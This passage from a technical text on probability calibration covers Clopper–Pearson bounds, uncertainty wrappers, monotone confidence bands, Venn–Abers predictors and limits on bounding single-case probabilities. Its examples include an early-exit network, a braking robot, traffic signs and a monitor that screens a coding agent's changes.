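The algorithm uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the first term from above and the second from below, and it lowers the threshold as far as the difference allows. With 20,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001, the results on the test set were:

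| Rule for using the exit | Error | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Never exit | 22.32% | 7.83 |
| Raw confidence | 22.34% | 6.60 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 22.22% | 6.83 |
| Histogram binning, no bounds | 24.54% | 4.62 |
| Clopper–Pearson bounds | 23.26% | 5.33 |

The error limit was 24.32%. Histogram binning was the fastest method but exceeded the limit because it treated estimated frequencies as exact. The bounds kept the error within the limit and reduced operations by 32%, but they used less than half of the two percentage points they were allowed. A larger calibration set would narrow the intervals and permit a lower threshold.

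The second application is a simulated robot that moves through furnished rooms using only camera images. A neural network steers it, but only about 30% of its runs avoid a collision. A second network predicts from each image the probability that the robot can no longer stop safely, so a high score here means danger. If the score reaches a threshold γ, the robot brakes and the run ends. The problem is to set γ as high as possible, so that the robot often reaches its goal, while keeping the share of unsafe runs below a limit ξ.

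Park and colleagues split the risk into two factors:

Pr(unsafe run) ≤ Pr(run is unsafe without braking) × Pr(predictor misses the danger).

They estimate the first factor from whole runs without the brake. For the second, they take the image from the first unsafe moment of each unsafe run and count how often the predictor raises the alarm on these images. They compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound for each factor, using half of δ for each. If 70% of runs are unsafe without braking and ξ is 10%, the predictor may miss about one danger in seven.

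With 20,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.01, the robot stayed within the limit, though it reached its goal less often than with a looser threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.5 exceeded the limit. Setting γ equal to ξ worked for some limits but failed for a limit of 3%. Histogram binning without bounds did about as well as the full method, so the bounds added a guarantee but no visible gain in safety in this experiment. The guarantee applies only to the simulator, and Park and colleagues leave extending it to a physical robot as an open problem.

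Both proofs skip the step of accounting for how the threshold is chosen. A Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for a threshold fixed in advance, but the algorithms try many thresholds on the calibration data and keep the most favourable one that passes. This does no harm for the robot, because raising γ can only increase the number of missed dangers, in both the calibration set and new runs. If a threshold that is much too high passes the check, one that is barely too high also passes, and the probability of the latter passing is at most δ.

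The early exit has no such protection. Raising its threshold shrinks both terms in the formula for the added error, so their difference can go up or down, and a search over thresholds can select one that passed by luck. The engineers could choose the threshold on separate images, or list the candidates in advance and divide δ among them.

### Bins made of operating conditions

Cases can be binned by the conditions in which the model has to work instead of by ranges of scores. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced a method that can do this, the uncertainty wrapper, which is a separate program around a model that it treats as a black box. The wrapper reports an upper bound on the probability that the model's output is wrong, and one minus that bound is a lower bound on the probability that the output is right.

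*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the wrapper forms its bins. Engineers list factors that could affect the model, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and a way to measure each. They then train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these factors, to separate conditions in which the model is often wrong from those in which it is usually right. Each leaf, or end of a branch, is a bin. The wrapper computes a bound for each leaf from failure counts in a second dataset that was not used to build the tree. Another part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the model is outside its intended scope, for example because the GPS places a car abroad.

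This addresses a weakness of score bins. For example, a tree that splits on whether a change includes a database migration could put those riskier changes in a separate leaf. But the tree can only separate changes by conditions that someone thought to measure.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tests a later version on German traffic signs. As a car approaches a sign, its camera takes a series of images, and the system takes a majority vote over the labels so far. The wrapper's tree also splits cases by features of the series, including how many of the earlier labels agree with the vote. To imitate real driving, the researchers added rain, haze, dirt and other defects to the images. The neural network mislabelled 7.89% of single images, and voting reduced this to 5.57%. For 65.9%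 of cases, the wrapper could bound the failure probability at 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

On the test images, the wrapper's measured overconfidence was zero to the precision reported. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the single images, as if the errors were independent, gave badly overconfident estimates, because whatever makes the network misread one image of a sign usually affects the next one too.

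The same dependence weakens the wrapper's own 99.9% confidence. An exact binomial bound of 0.72% on the failure rate needs about 956 independent cases without a failure at that confidence. The calibration set had almost 110,000 images, but they came from only 392 original series, each copied 28 times with different defects. If the copies added no independent information, even 392 series without a failure would support a bound of only 1.7%. The varied defects add some information, so the right bound is probably between 0.72% and 1.7%. Groß and colleagues also set the 99.9% separately for each leaf. Their tree could be up to eight levels deep and so have as many as 256 leaves, in which case the chance of at least one wrong bound could reach 26%.

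The wrapper's developers also compared it with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found the wrapper more reliable for estimating the probability that a single label is wrong, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. Combining the two methods worked best for producing sets of labels.

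With wrappers, as with score bins, the bound jumps at the edges. If a tree for detecting pedestrians splits at a distance of 15 metres, the reported risk can change sharply between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the real risk hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes, including random forests, which average the results of many trees. All five reduced the jumps, but they were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree. Averaging can also break the guarantee, because if a case belongs to a leaf with a 5% failure rate and the average includes a leaf with a bound of 1%, the averaged bound can fall below 5%.

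## Lower bounds that follow the score

A single lower bound for a whole bin is often too high for the bin's lowest scores, so a driver who sets the speed from each score can't rely on it.

Suppose a bin holds 1,000 calibration cases and the true frequency rises steadily from 0.90 at its left edge to 1.00 at its right. About 950 of the cases will be successes, which gives a 99% lower bound of 0.93. That bound is correct for the bin's average of 0.95 but too high for the cases with true frequencies below 0.93, which make up nearly a third of the bin. More data makes the problem worse, because with 100,000 cases the bound rises to 0.948 and is too high for almost half of them.

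Narrower bins reduce the problem but hold fewer cases, so their bounds are lower. Allikivi and colleagues instead use a group of cases to provide a bound only for its highest-scoring member.

### A window that ends at the score

The method needs a calibration set, a confidence level q (such as 0.99) and a window length m:

1. Sort the calibration cases by score, from lowest to highest.
2. For position k, take the labels of m cases: the one at k and the m − 1 just below it.
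3. Count the successes t among them and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, L = the (1 − q) quantile of Beta(t, m − t + 1).
4. Assign L to position k only, then move up one position and repeat.

A new case whose score falls between two calibration scores can take the bound of the lower one. The lowest m − 1 positions get no bound because they have no full window below them, so a cautious user has to use 0 there.

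For example, suppose a window has 1,000 cases with 999 successes, and q = 0.99. If every case had the same true frequency θ, the chance of at least 999 successes would be θ^1000 + 1000 θ^999 (1 − θ). Setting this to 0.01 gives the bound, θ = 0.993.

Allikivi and colleagues report the same value, but the formula printed in their paper uses the q-th quantile of the Beta distribution instead of the (1 − q)-th. This must be a slip, because their own definition of the bound leads to the (1 − q)-th. The 99th percentile of Beta(999, 2) is also 0.99985, which is higher than the observed success rate of 0.999 and so can't be a cautious bound. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) also gives the correct form.

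### Why the window stops at k

The method assumes the true calibration map is monotonic, meaning a higher score never goes with a lower true frequency. Every case in the window then has a true frequency of at most c_k, the frequency at position k.

To see why the bound is valid, suppose each label is 1 if a random number between 0 and 1 is no larger than the case's true frequency, and 0 otherwise. If we raise every frequency in the window to c_k and keep the same random numbers, labels can change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. The number of successes, and therefore the bound, can only rise or stay the same.

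After this change, all m cases have the same frequency c_k, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson guarantee ensures that the bound exceeds c_k with probability at most 1 − q. The bound from the real labels is never higher than this one, so it can't exceed c_k more often. If the window extended to the right of k, it would include cases that may be safer than k, and the argument would fail.

The published proof reaches the same conclusion by raising the frequencies one at a time. Dimitriadis and colleagues had proved the result two years earlier, as a step towards a stronger guarantee.

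The bound is lower than it needs to be when the frequency rises steeply within the window, so the choice of m matters. Suppose that a calibration set has 10,000 cases, with a true frequency that rises steadily from 0.90 to 1.00, and consider the position where it is 0.99. If the successes in each window match its average frequency, the 99% bounds are:

| Window length | Average frequency in the window | Lower bound at k |
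|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9895 | 0.935 |
| 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| 5,000 | 0.965 | 0.958 |

A short window contains too little evidence, while a long one extends down to cases that are much less safe. The best window is therefore longer when the map is flat near k and shorter when it is steep.

### Trying many window lengths

The best window length varies. Computing a bound for every length and keeping the highest would give a bound that is too high more often than 1 − q allows, because this selects for windows where the event happened unusually often by chance.

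Allikivi and colleagues use simulation to correct for the selection. They choose a few hundred or a few thousand candidate frequencies θ. For each θ, they simulate 10,000 to 100,000 sequences of labels with that constant frequency, compute the highest bound over all window lengths in each sequence, and record the 99th percentile of these bounds. They then compute the highest bound on the real data and report the θ whose 99th percentile matches it. The simulation is slow, but it runs only once for each combination of length range and confidence level.

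The proof still works because flipping a label from 0 to 1 can't lower the count in any window, and so can't lower the highest bound. Any other statistic with this property would also work, such as the length of the run of successes ending at k.

### How often the bounds were too high

Allikivi and colleagues also tested these methods in the simulation that showed ordinary calibration to be overconfident about half the time. They checked each method at one random position in each calibration set of about 10,000 cases. They used q = 0.99 and windows of 2,000 cases, except for the method that tries many lengths, which used windows of 100 to 2,000.

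They also tested more conservative versions, which cap every map at about 0.998, the highest value that a window of 2,000 can support. For the methods designed or adapted to be cautious, these versions also lower any bound that is greater than the bound at a higher score.

| Method | Too high, as computed | Too high, conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| One window of 2,000 | 0.19% | 0.007% |
| Many windows, 100 to 2,000 | 0.63% | 0.007% |
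| Isotonic bins with Clopper–Pearson bounds | 2.0% | 0.68% |
| The same, with small bins merged | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Simplified Venn–Abers, lower value | 40% | 39% |
| Platt scaling | 50% | 49% |
| Beta calibration, a more flexible curve | 51% | 46% |
| Isotonic regression | 55% | 49% |

Only the two window methods stayed within the permitted 1% without adjustment. The one that tries many window lengths came closer to the limit, which suggests that its bounds are tighter. In the speed-choice example, Allikivi and colleagues calculated the expected outcome at every score for each map and used the 1st percentile to measure how bad the worst cases were. With the conservative versions of both window methods, this percentile was never negative, and it was higher for the method that tries many lengths.

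Merging small isotonic bins is meant to make the estimates more reliable, but it more than quadrupled the error rate. This is probably because a merged bin covers a wider range of true frequencies, which worsens the flaw at the left end of bins.

The table also shows that a cap achieves little by itself. In *Probability Bounding*, Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues (2026) learn a cap on the predicted probabilities by minimising prediction error on validation data. The cap reduced calibration error on four datasets, but the method does not guarantee that a capped probability is below the true one.

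The experiment used only synthetic, monotonic true maps, so it can't show what happens when the central assumption fails. It also covered only true frequencies between 0.9 and 1, and the researchers chose the window length after trying several on similar simulated data. A window of 2,000 cases can't support a bound above 0.998, however safe the system is. A bound of 0.999 at the same confidence needs a window of at least 4,603 cases, all successes.

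The guarantee covers each position separately, not the whole map at once, so up to 17% of the bounds in a single map could be too high. These errors cluster because neighbouring windows of 2,000 cases share 1,999 labels, so one lucky stretch of data can raise hundreds of bounds together. A system that often produces scores in that stretch would then be repeatedly overconfident.

### Bounds that hold at every score at once

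A confidence band avoids this problem by making all the bounds correct together, with a chosen probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues build one from the same windows. Their band has an upper edge as well, but the lower edge alone works like this:

1. List every window of neighbouring cases, of every length. With N different scores there are N(N + 1)/2 of them.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound for each window, with an error probability of α divided by the number of windows.
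3. At any score s, report the highest bound among the windows that lie entirely at or below s.

By the union bound, the bounds from all windows hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Each bound is valid for the top score in its window and, because the map is monotonic, for every higher score. The highest bound that applies to a score is therefore also valid, so there is no need to choose a window length. The lower edge never falls as the score rises.

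Each window gets a much smaller error probability, which lowers the bounds. A set of 10,000 cases with different scores has about 50 million windows, so with α = 0.01 each window gets an error probability of 0.0000000002. The lower bound from the 999 successes in 1,000 cases then falls from 0.993 to 0.975. In the example with a steadily rising frequency, the bound where the true frequency is 0.99 falls from about 0.97 to about 0.95.

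Searching fewer windows makes the band cheaper. Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, prove that the guarantee holds for any set of windows. They find no set that is best in general, because a larger one offers more chances of a good fit but leaves less of α for each window. The choice must not depend on the labels, or the analyst could again pick a lucky stretch. For 10,000 cases and α = 0.01, these are the bounds that 2,000 successes in a row would support:

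| Windows used | Number of windows | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One window, valid at one position only | 1 | 0.9977 |
| Length 2,000, ending at every 500th case | 17 | 0.9963 |
| All runs of whole blocks of 100 cases | 5,050 | 0.9935 |
| Length 2,000, ending at every possible case | 8,001 | 0.9932 |
| Every window | 50,005,000 | 0.9889 |

With 17 windows, a lower bound guaranteed for the whole map is only slightly looser than one guaranteed for a single position. But the bound can change only at every 500th case, so it stays too low where the map rises steeply. Dimitriadis and colleagues similarly let windows begin and end only at scores on a fixed grid. In their simulations, this made the band narrower except where the true map was very steep.

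By the same reasoning, if the true map is monotonic, an ordinary bin's lower bound is valid for every score above that bin. A company with ten fixed bins could therefore repair its bounds by giving each change the highest bound from the bins below its own. The bounds would then hold at every score, but changes in the top bin would get a bound calculated from less safe changes.

### How wide the bands are

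Yang and Barber (2017) introduced the earliest of these bands in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, building it from the isotonic fit instead of the raw labels. They prove that isotonic regression never increases the largest error in the window averages, when each error is weighted by the square root of the window's length. Random noise rarely makes this error large, so the averages of the fitted curve are usually close to those of the true one. For each window ending at the score, the method subtracts from the fitted average a margin that shrinks as the window gets longer. The largest result is the lower edge of the band.

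For success-or-failure data, this margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes it wider than necessary for probabilities near 1. With 10,000 cases and α = 0.01, a run of 2,000 successes would give a lower edge of 0.925, compared with 0.989 for the Clopper–Pearson version. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that their band is never wider than Yang and Barber's, and in their simulations the improvement was largest near 0 and 1.

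Both bands are wider than they need to be. In a simulation with a 90% target, Yang and Barber found that their band contained the whole true curve essentially every time and was about 17% wider than necessary. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested sets of 512 to 32,768 cases with a 95% target. For monotonic maps, the share of true values inside their band was always above 99.8%. The main reason is probably the union bound, which counts millions of overlapping windows as separate chances of error.

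The width also depends on the shape of the true map. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width shrinks in flat regions with the square root of the number of cases, but in rising regions only with the cube root. Halving it takes four times as much data in a flat region and eight times as much in a rising one. Dimitriadis and colleagues say their band needs at least 5,000 cases to be narrow enough to be useful.

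Their main application used a much larger dataset, US birth records from 2017, to predict whether a baby would have a low birth weight. They held out a million births to check the predictions. For births with a predicted risk of 5%, the best of their three models had a 95% band from 4.6% to 6.7%. Because the predicted event is the harm, the upper edge of the band is the cautious estimate, so even with a million cases a cautious user would have to raise the predicted risk by about a third.

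Newer work has mostly extended the bands to other kinds of data. Delong and colleagues cover counts and amounts as well as binary outcomes, with insurance pricing as a main use. For binary outcomes, their band is the same as the 2022 band. *Adaptive confidence bands for a continuous treatment effect curve under shape constraints* (2026) extends an older method by Dümbgen, which makes better use of overlapping windows, to irregularly spaced data and treatment effects. The original theory applies directly to finite samples only if the errors are exactly Gaussian and the data points lie on a regular grid, so it doesn't directly cover labels of 0 and 1.

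### When higher scores are not safer

All these bounds depend on the scores being in the right order. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) argues that this is reasonable to expect, because classifiers are trained to separate good cases from bad. But it also explains that no finite sample can verify that a map has bounded variation. Every monotonic map has bounded variation, so no finite sample can prove that a map is monotonic either.

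If the lower edge of a band rises above the upper edge at some score, no monotonic map fits between them, and the user can reject the assumption of monotonicity with the band's level of confidence. This happened with a birth-weight model that treated the week of pregnancy as a continuous number instead of sorting it into categories. The edges crossed for predicted risks between 0.1% and 2.7%, so the model's order was wrong among the births with the lowest predicted risks.

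The test misses small violations. Dimitriadis and colleagues tried it on simulated maps that fall in the middle before rising again. From their formula for the maps, the size of each fall can be worked out:

| Fall in true frequency | Detected with 2,048 cases | With 8,192 cases | With 32,768 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 points | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| 14 points | 1% | 71% | 100% |
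| 27 points | 81% | 100% | 100% |

A fall of three points would matter a lot to a driver or a company that relies on a bound of 0.98. A user who knows the largest possible fall can restore the guarantee by subtracting it from the lower edge, and Yang and Barber give a similar correction for nearly monotonic data. But the crossing edges give only a minimum size for the fall, so subtracting that amount may not be enough.

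Some of the coding agent's harmful changes may look especially harmless and get the highest scores. Suppose the true frequency of harmless changes is only 0.95 among the 100 highest-scoring changes in the calibration set and 0.995 among the next 1,900. A window of all 2,000 will typically contain 14 or 15 harmful changes and give a 99% bound of about 0.987, which is almost four points too high for the top 100. A separate bin for the top 100 would typically get a bound of about 0.87. That bound is low but correct for the bin's average, because a fixed bin's bound doesn't depend on the scores being in the right order.

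*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) also uses isotonic regression without assuming that the true relationship is monotonic. The method requires only exchangeable data, and its bands are wider where similar cases are rare. The band is guaranteed to contain a calibrated forecast, but that forecast may lie anywhere between the edges, so the lower edge is not a guaranteed lower bound on the true frequency at each score.

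## Venn–Abers predictors and what their two probabilities mean

Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, test how sensitive the output of isotonic regression is to adding the new case to the data. The new case's label is unknown, so they fit the regression twice, once with each possible label. The two fits give a pair of probabilities with its own guarantee, which doesn't require the true calibration map to be monotonic. The pair is not a confidence interval, although some researchers interpret it as one.

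The method has three steps:

1. Add the new case to the calibration set with label 0, run isotonic regression, and record the fitted value at the new case as p₀.
2. Do the same with label 1 and record the fitted value as p₁.
3. Report both.

For example, suppose four calibration cases have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the new case has a score of 0.7.

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 (new) | 0.8 |
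|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, new case as 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Labels, new case as 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The pair is 1/3 and 1. It is this wide because one label matters a great deal among so few cases.

The method belongs to a broader family, the Venn predictors. These sort the cases into groups by any rule that ignores their order, and report the share of successes in the new case's group under each label. In a Venn–Abers predictor, the groups are the blocks that isotonic regression forms. ("Abers" comes from the initials of the authors who introduced that technique.)

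### The guarantee

Let Y be the true label of the new case, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Let P_Y be the member of the pair that goes with this label, so P_Y is p₁ if the case turns out safe and p₀ if it doesn't. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the model learned from other data, then

Pr(Y = 1 | P_Y) = P_Y.

In other words, P_Y is perfectly calibrated. Vovk and Petej proved this for independent draws, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a proof that needs only exchangeability.

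The example shows why it works. Suppose the new case at 0.7 is in fact safe. The five cases together have labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and fitted values 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1. Because the cases are exchangeable, any of the five was equally likely to be the new one:

| New case | True label | Reported pair | P_Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 |
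| 0.7 | 1 | 1/3 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 1 |

P_Y is 1/2 in two rows, one of them safe; 1 in two rows, both safe; and 0 in one row, which is unsafe. The share of safe cases among rows with the same P_Y always equals P_Y, because the fitted value of a block is the share of safe cases in it and the new case is equally likely to be any of its members. Averaging over all the sets of cases that could have arisen gives the theorem.

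But P_Y depends on the label, so nobody can compute it when the prediction is needed. Someone who sees the pair 1/2 and 1 can't tell whether the calibrated value is 1/2, as in the third row, or 1, as in the fifth. Always taking the upper value doesn't work, since it is 1 in three rows and only two of those cases are safe. Van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, extend the theorem to numerical outcomes, such as how much medical care a person uses. They point out that we typically can't tell which prediction is the calibrated one without the true outcome, and that this limitation appears unavoidable with finite samples.

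### Why the pair is not a confidence interval

Manokhin and Grønhaug describe the pair as an interval "guaranteed to contain the true probability". *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* more carefully states that some random variable between the two values is perfectly calibrated. This is a much weaker claim, because the random variable may depend on the true label Y. Even a predictor that always reports the pair 0 and 1 satisfies it, since P_Y then equals Y.

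A narrow pair of probabilities can satisfy the theorem without containing the true frequency. Vovk and Petej describe a predictor that ignores its input and, after k successes in l calibration cases, reports k/(l + 1) and (k + 1)/(l + 1). A Venn–Abers predictor does the same if the model gives every case the same score. Suppose l is 1,000 and half of all cases are safe. The true frequency of 0.5 then lies between the two values only if k is 500, which happens 2.5% of the time. In about 49% of calibration sets, both values are too high.

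The pair is narrow because it reflects how far one label can move the fitted value, whereas a confidence interval must allow for chance in all the labels. According to van der Laan and Alaa, blocks in isotonic regression typically hold on the order of n^(2/3) of the n calibration cases, which is about 460 when n is 10,000. One extra label moves a block's average by about 0.2 percentage points. If 90% of the cases in the block are safe, the standard error of that average is 1.4 points, about seven times as much.

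At the top of the scale, this makes the lower value too optimistic. Suppose the calibration set holds 1,000 successes and no failures, and a new case scores higher than all of them. With label 0, the new case merges with all the others into one block, so the lower value is 1000/1001, or 0.999. The 99% Clopper–Pearson lower bound from the same data is 0.995, which allows for a failure rate more than four times as high. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives 0.999 only at a confidence level of 63%. The level is about the same for any long run of n successes without a failure, because 1 − (n/(n + 1))^n approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as n grows.

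The problem isn't limited to perfect records. For a new case above all the others, the lower value works out as

p₀ = the largest value of t/(m + 1) over all m,

where t is the number of successes among the m highest-scoring calibration cases. Isotonic regression therefore picks the most flattering window, without the correction that Allikivi and colleagues apply when they try many window lengths. If the true frequency is 0.95 at every score and there are 1,000 calibration cases, this lower value is above 0.95 in nearly 90% of calibration sets. At a randomly chosen score the error is less common, but in Allikivi and colleagues' simulations the lower value of a simplified version was still too high 40% of the time.

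### Faster versions

The original method includes the new case in the training data, so engineers must retrain the model twice for every prediction. In *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) instead train the model once on part of the data and use the rest as the calibration set, as in the example above. This inductive version keeps the guarantee but leaves less data for training.

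The method is also fast because the pair of probabilities depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores, so a program can compute every possible pair in advance. With k calibration cases, this takes time proportional to k log k, mostly for sorting, and each later lookup takes time proportional to log k.

The simplified version trains the model once on all the data and calibrates it on the same data. This avoids splitting the data but loses the guarantee. Vovk and Petej prove this with a model that memorises its training cases, gives each of them a score of 0 or 1, and gives every unseen case a score of 2. Half of all cases are positive, but two-thirds of the training cases with a score of 1 are. A new case always scores higher than the whole calibration set, so its two probabilities are about 2/3 and 1, although the true frequency is 1/2. Vovk and Petej call this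 example artificial and hope that the method is nearly valid in practice. But when Vovk and colleagues reused the training data in this way, the results were very poor for one of their six classifiers, a set of averaged decision trees that was otherwise the best.

Cross Venn–Abers prediction avoids wasting data by dividing it into several parts. Each part serves once as the calibration set for a model trained on the others, and a formula then merges the resulting pairs of probabilities into one number. Experiments support the calibration of this number, but there is no proof.

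### Merging the pair into one number

Most users want a single probability. Vovk and Petej choose the p that minimises the worst-case regret, meaning the extra loss from having reported p instead of the member of the pair that matches the true label. Under log-loss, the regret is ln(p₁/p) if the case is safe and ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) if it isn't. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

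p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For the pair 1/3 and 1, the merged value is 0.6. The midpoint would be 0.67, and the rule always pulls the result from the midpoint towards one half. For a monitor whose reports are mostly near 1, this makes the result more cautious, but only slightly, because the two probabilities in each pair are close together. With 1,000 successes and no failures, the merged value at the top is 1001/1002, slightly higher than the lower of the two probabilities. The theorem no longer covers the merged value.

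Merging the two probabilities prevents the worst failure of isotonic regression, because the result is never exactly 0 or 1. Vovk and Petej tested six classifiers on nine small datasets. In every combination, plain isotonic regression gave at least one test case a probability of 0 or 1 that turned out wrong, which makes the log-loss infinite. Vovk and colleagues later tested the inductive version with 1,000 calibration cases, and the merged probability had a lower log-loss than Platt scaling for all six classifiers.

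Manokhin and Grønhaug ran a much larger comparison, testing five calibration methods with 21 classifiers on 30 two-class problems. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log-loss by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.75% for Platt scaling. Beta calibration helped more often, in 67.1% of cases against 63.2% for Venn–Abers, but Venn–Abers had fewer extreme failures. Brier scores improved less, by 4.1% with Venn–Abers, 3.9% with beta calibration and 3.7% with isotonic regression. Pearsonify, a recent method, made both scores worse.

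These averages combine very different results. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, but harmed CatBoost, one of the strongest models in the study. The other top models seldom gained from it. Venn–Abers also more than doubled the average processor time for making predictions. Manokhin and Grønhaug used default settings and a single round of cross-validation, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. They scored only the merged probability, with measures that penalise errors in both directions, so their results don't show how often the lower probability is below the truth.

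### When the lower value is cautious enough

The theorem does imply a one-sided guarantee for decisions with a fixed threshold. Suppose the company with the coding agent accepts a change without review whenever the lower value is at least τ. For a harmful change, P_Y is the lower value, so every harmful change that the company accepts has a P_Y of at least τ. Because P_Y is calibrated, at most a share 1 − τ of all changes with such a P_Y are harmful. And since P_Y is never above the upper value,

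Pr(accepted and harmful) ≤ (1 − τ) × Pr(upper value ≥ τ).

If τ is 0.97 and the upper value reaches 0.97 for 60% of changes, at most 1.8% of all changes are both accepted and harmful. This guarantee is marginal, so the rate can be higher with an unlucky calibration set. It also doesn't limit the share of harmful changes among those accepted. If every change has a true 0.95 probability of being harmless, 5% of the accepted changes are harmful, whatever the threshold.

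The lower value is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that runs many separately calibrated monitors and only needs to limit the total number of harmful changes it accepts. A wide gap between the two values is also a useful warning, because it means the estimate rests on few comparable cases, but a narrow gap doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

The lower value isn't cautious enough for someone who has one calibration set and adjusts the level of risk to each reported probability. In the speed-choice example with l = 2, if the road is clear 99.7% of the time at every score, about 5% of calibration sets with 1,000 cases contain no failures. With such a set, a driver who acts on the lower value of 0.999 at the top score has an expected loss of about 250. Acting on the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.995 gives an expected gain of about 70, out of a possible 83.

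## Bounding the probability for a single case

A reviewer looking at a database migration wants to know how likely that migration is to be harmless. A bound on the frequency of harmless changes at its score doesn't bound that probability. In the earlier example, 99% of the changes that scored 0.98 were harmless, but only 90% of the migrations among them were. As the calibration set grows, the lower bound for that score approaches 0.99, which is nine percentage points too high for migrations.

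A separate bound for migrations removes that error, but their 0.90 is an average too. Each migration might have a 90% chance of being harmless. Or nine in ten might be certain to be harmless and the tenth certain to cause damage. The reviewer wants

π(x) = Pr(safe | input = x),

where x is the full description of this one migration.

### Two worlds with the same data

In world A, every migration is harmless with probability 0.9, while in world B, 90% of migrations are always harmless and 10% never are, with no visible pattern to distinguish them. No migration occurs twice. In either world, the calibration set is a list of different migrations, each labelled harmless with probability 0.9, independently of the others, so no analysis of the list can show which world it came from. Zhao and Ermon (2021) make the same point about patients in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, because estimating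 a probability from frequencies requires several identical cases and no two patients are identical.

Suppose that a lower bound must be correct for at least 95% of migrations. In world B, any bound above 0 is wrong for the harmful tenth. If a method gives a positive bound to a share q of migrations, a tenth of those are harmful, so the method is wrong for 0.1q of all migrations. This can't exceed 0.05, so q is at most one half. The method gets the same data in world A, so it must also report 0 for at least half of the migrations there, although 0.9 would be correct for all of them.

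### What the theorems rule out

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a general version. The theorem covers any method whose interval for π(x) contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ for every data distribution. Although this guarantee is only marginal, the interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − δ if no single input has positive probability. A lower bound L gives the interval from L to 1, which contains the label 0 only if L is 0.

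Barber also worked out how short such intervals can be on average. If π(x) equals the same value c at every input, with c above one half, the average length is at least

1 − δ / (2(1 − c)) if δ < 1 − c,

(1 − c) / (2δ) if 1 − c ≤ δ < ½.

Neither formula contains the number of calibration cases, so more data can't push the length below these limits. For δ = 0.05, they allow the following lower bounds:

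| True probability at every input | Highest possible average bound | Highest bound if all inputs get the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Barber gives a construction that approaches the values in the middle column when the underlying model is good, but the lower end of its interval depends on a random number drawn for each new case. In the first row, the bound is 0 half the time and otherwise falls anywhere up to 1, so few drivers would want to use it to set their speed.

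The bound in the last column, 1 − (1 − c)/δ, comes from Markov's inequality and needs no random numbers. If 99% of all cases are safe, at least 95% of cases have a true probability of being safe of 0.80 or more. If more than 5% had a failure probability above 20%, those cases alone would push the overall failure rate above 1%.

This turns any bound on an average into a weaker bound on single cases. In the earlier example, a bin with 500 successes in 500 cases had a lower bound of 0.989, so at least 95% of the cases in that bin have a true probability of about 0.79 or more. Raising the 0.79 to 0.99 would require the company to show an average of 0.9995, which takes about 6,000 cases without a failure instead of 299 (for one bin at 95% confidence). The remaining 5% could still all be migrations.

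Gupta and colleagues proved a similar theorem for scores. Suppose a method outputs an interval for c(s), the frequency at a score s, with a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. If the scores are continuous, so that no single score has positive probability, the interval must again contain the label with probability at least 1 − δ. For some distributions, its average length is at least 0.5 − δ, however large the calibration set. Without further assumptions, a method therefore has to group scores, so binning can have such a guarantee but Platt scaling of a continuous score can't. The theorem doesn't apply to the bounds that vary with the score, because they assume that c(s) is monotonic.

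An analyst can also assume smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities, and use neighbouring cases in place of repeats. Barber cites the classical result that, when π(x) can't change faster than a known rate, the error shrinks with the number of cases n as n^(−1/(2 + d)), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. The analyst must know the maximum rate at which π(x) changes, because no method can learn it from the data and still guarantee a correspondingly short interval at a chosen input.

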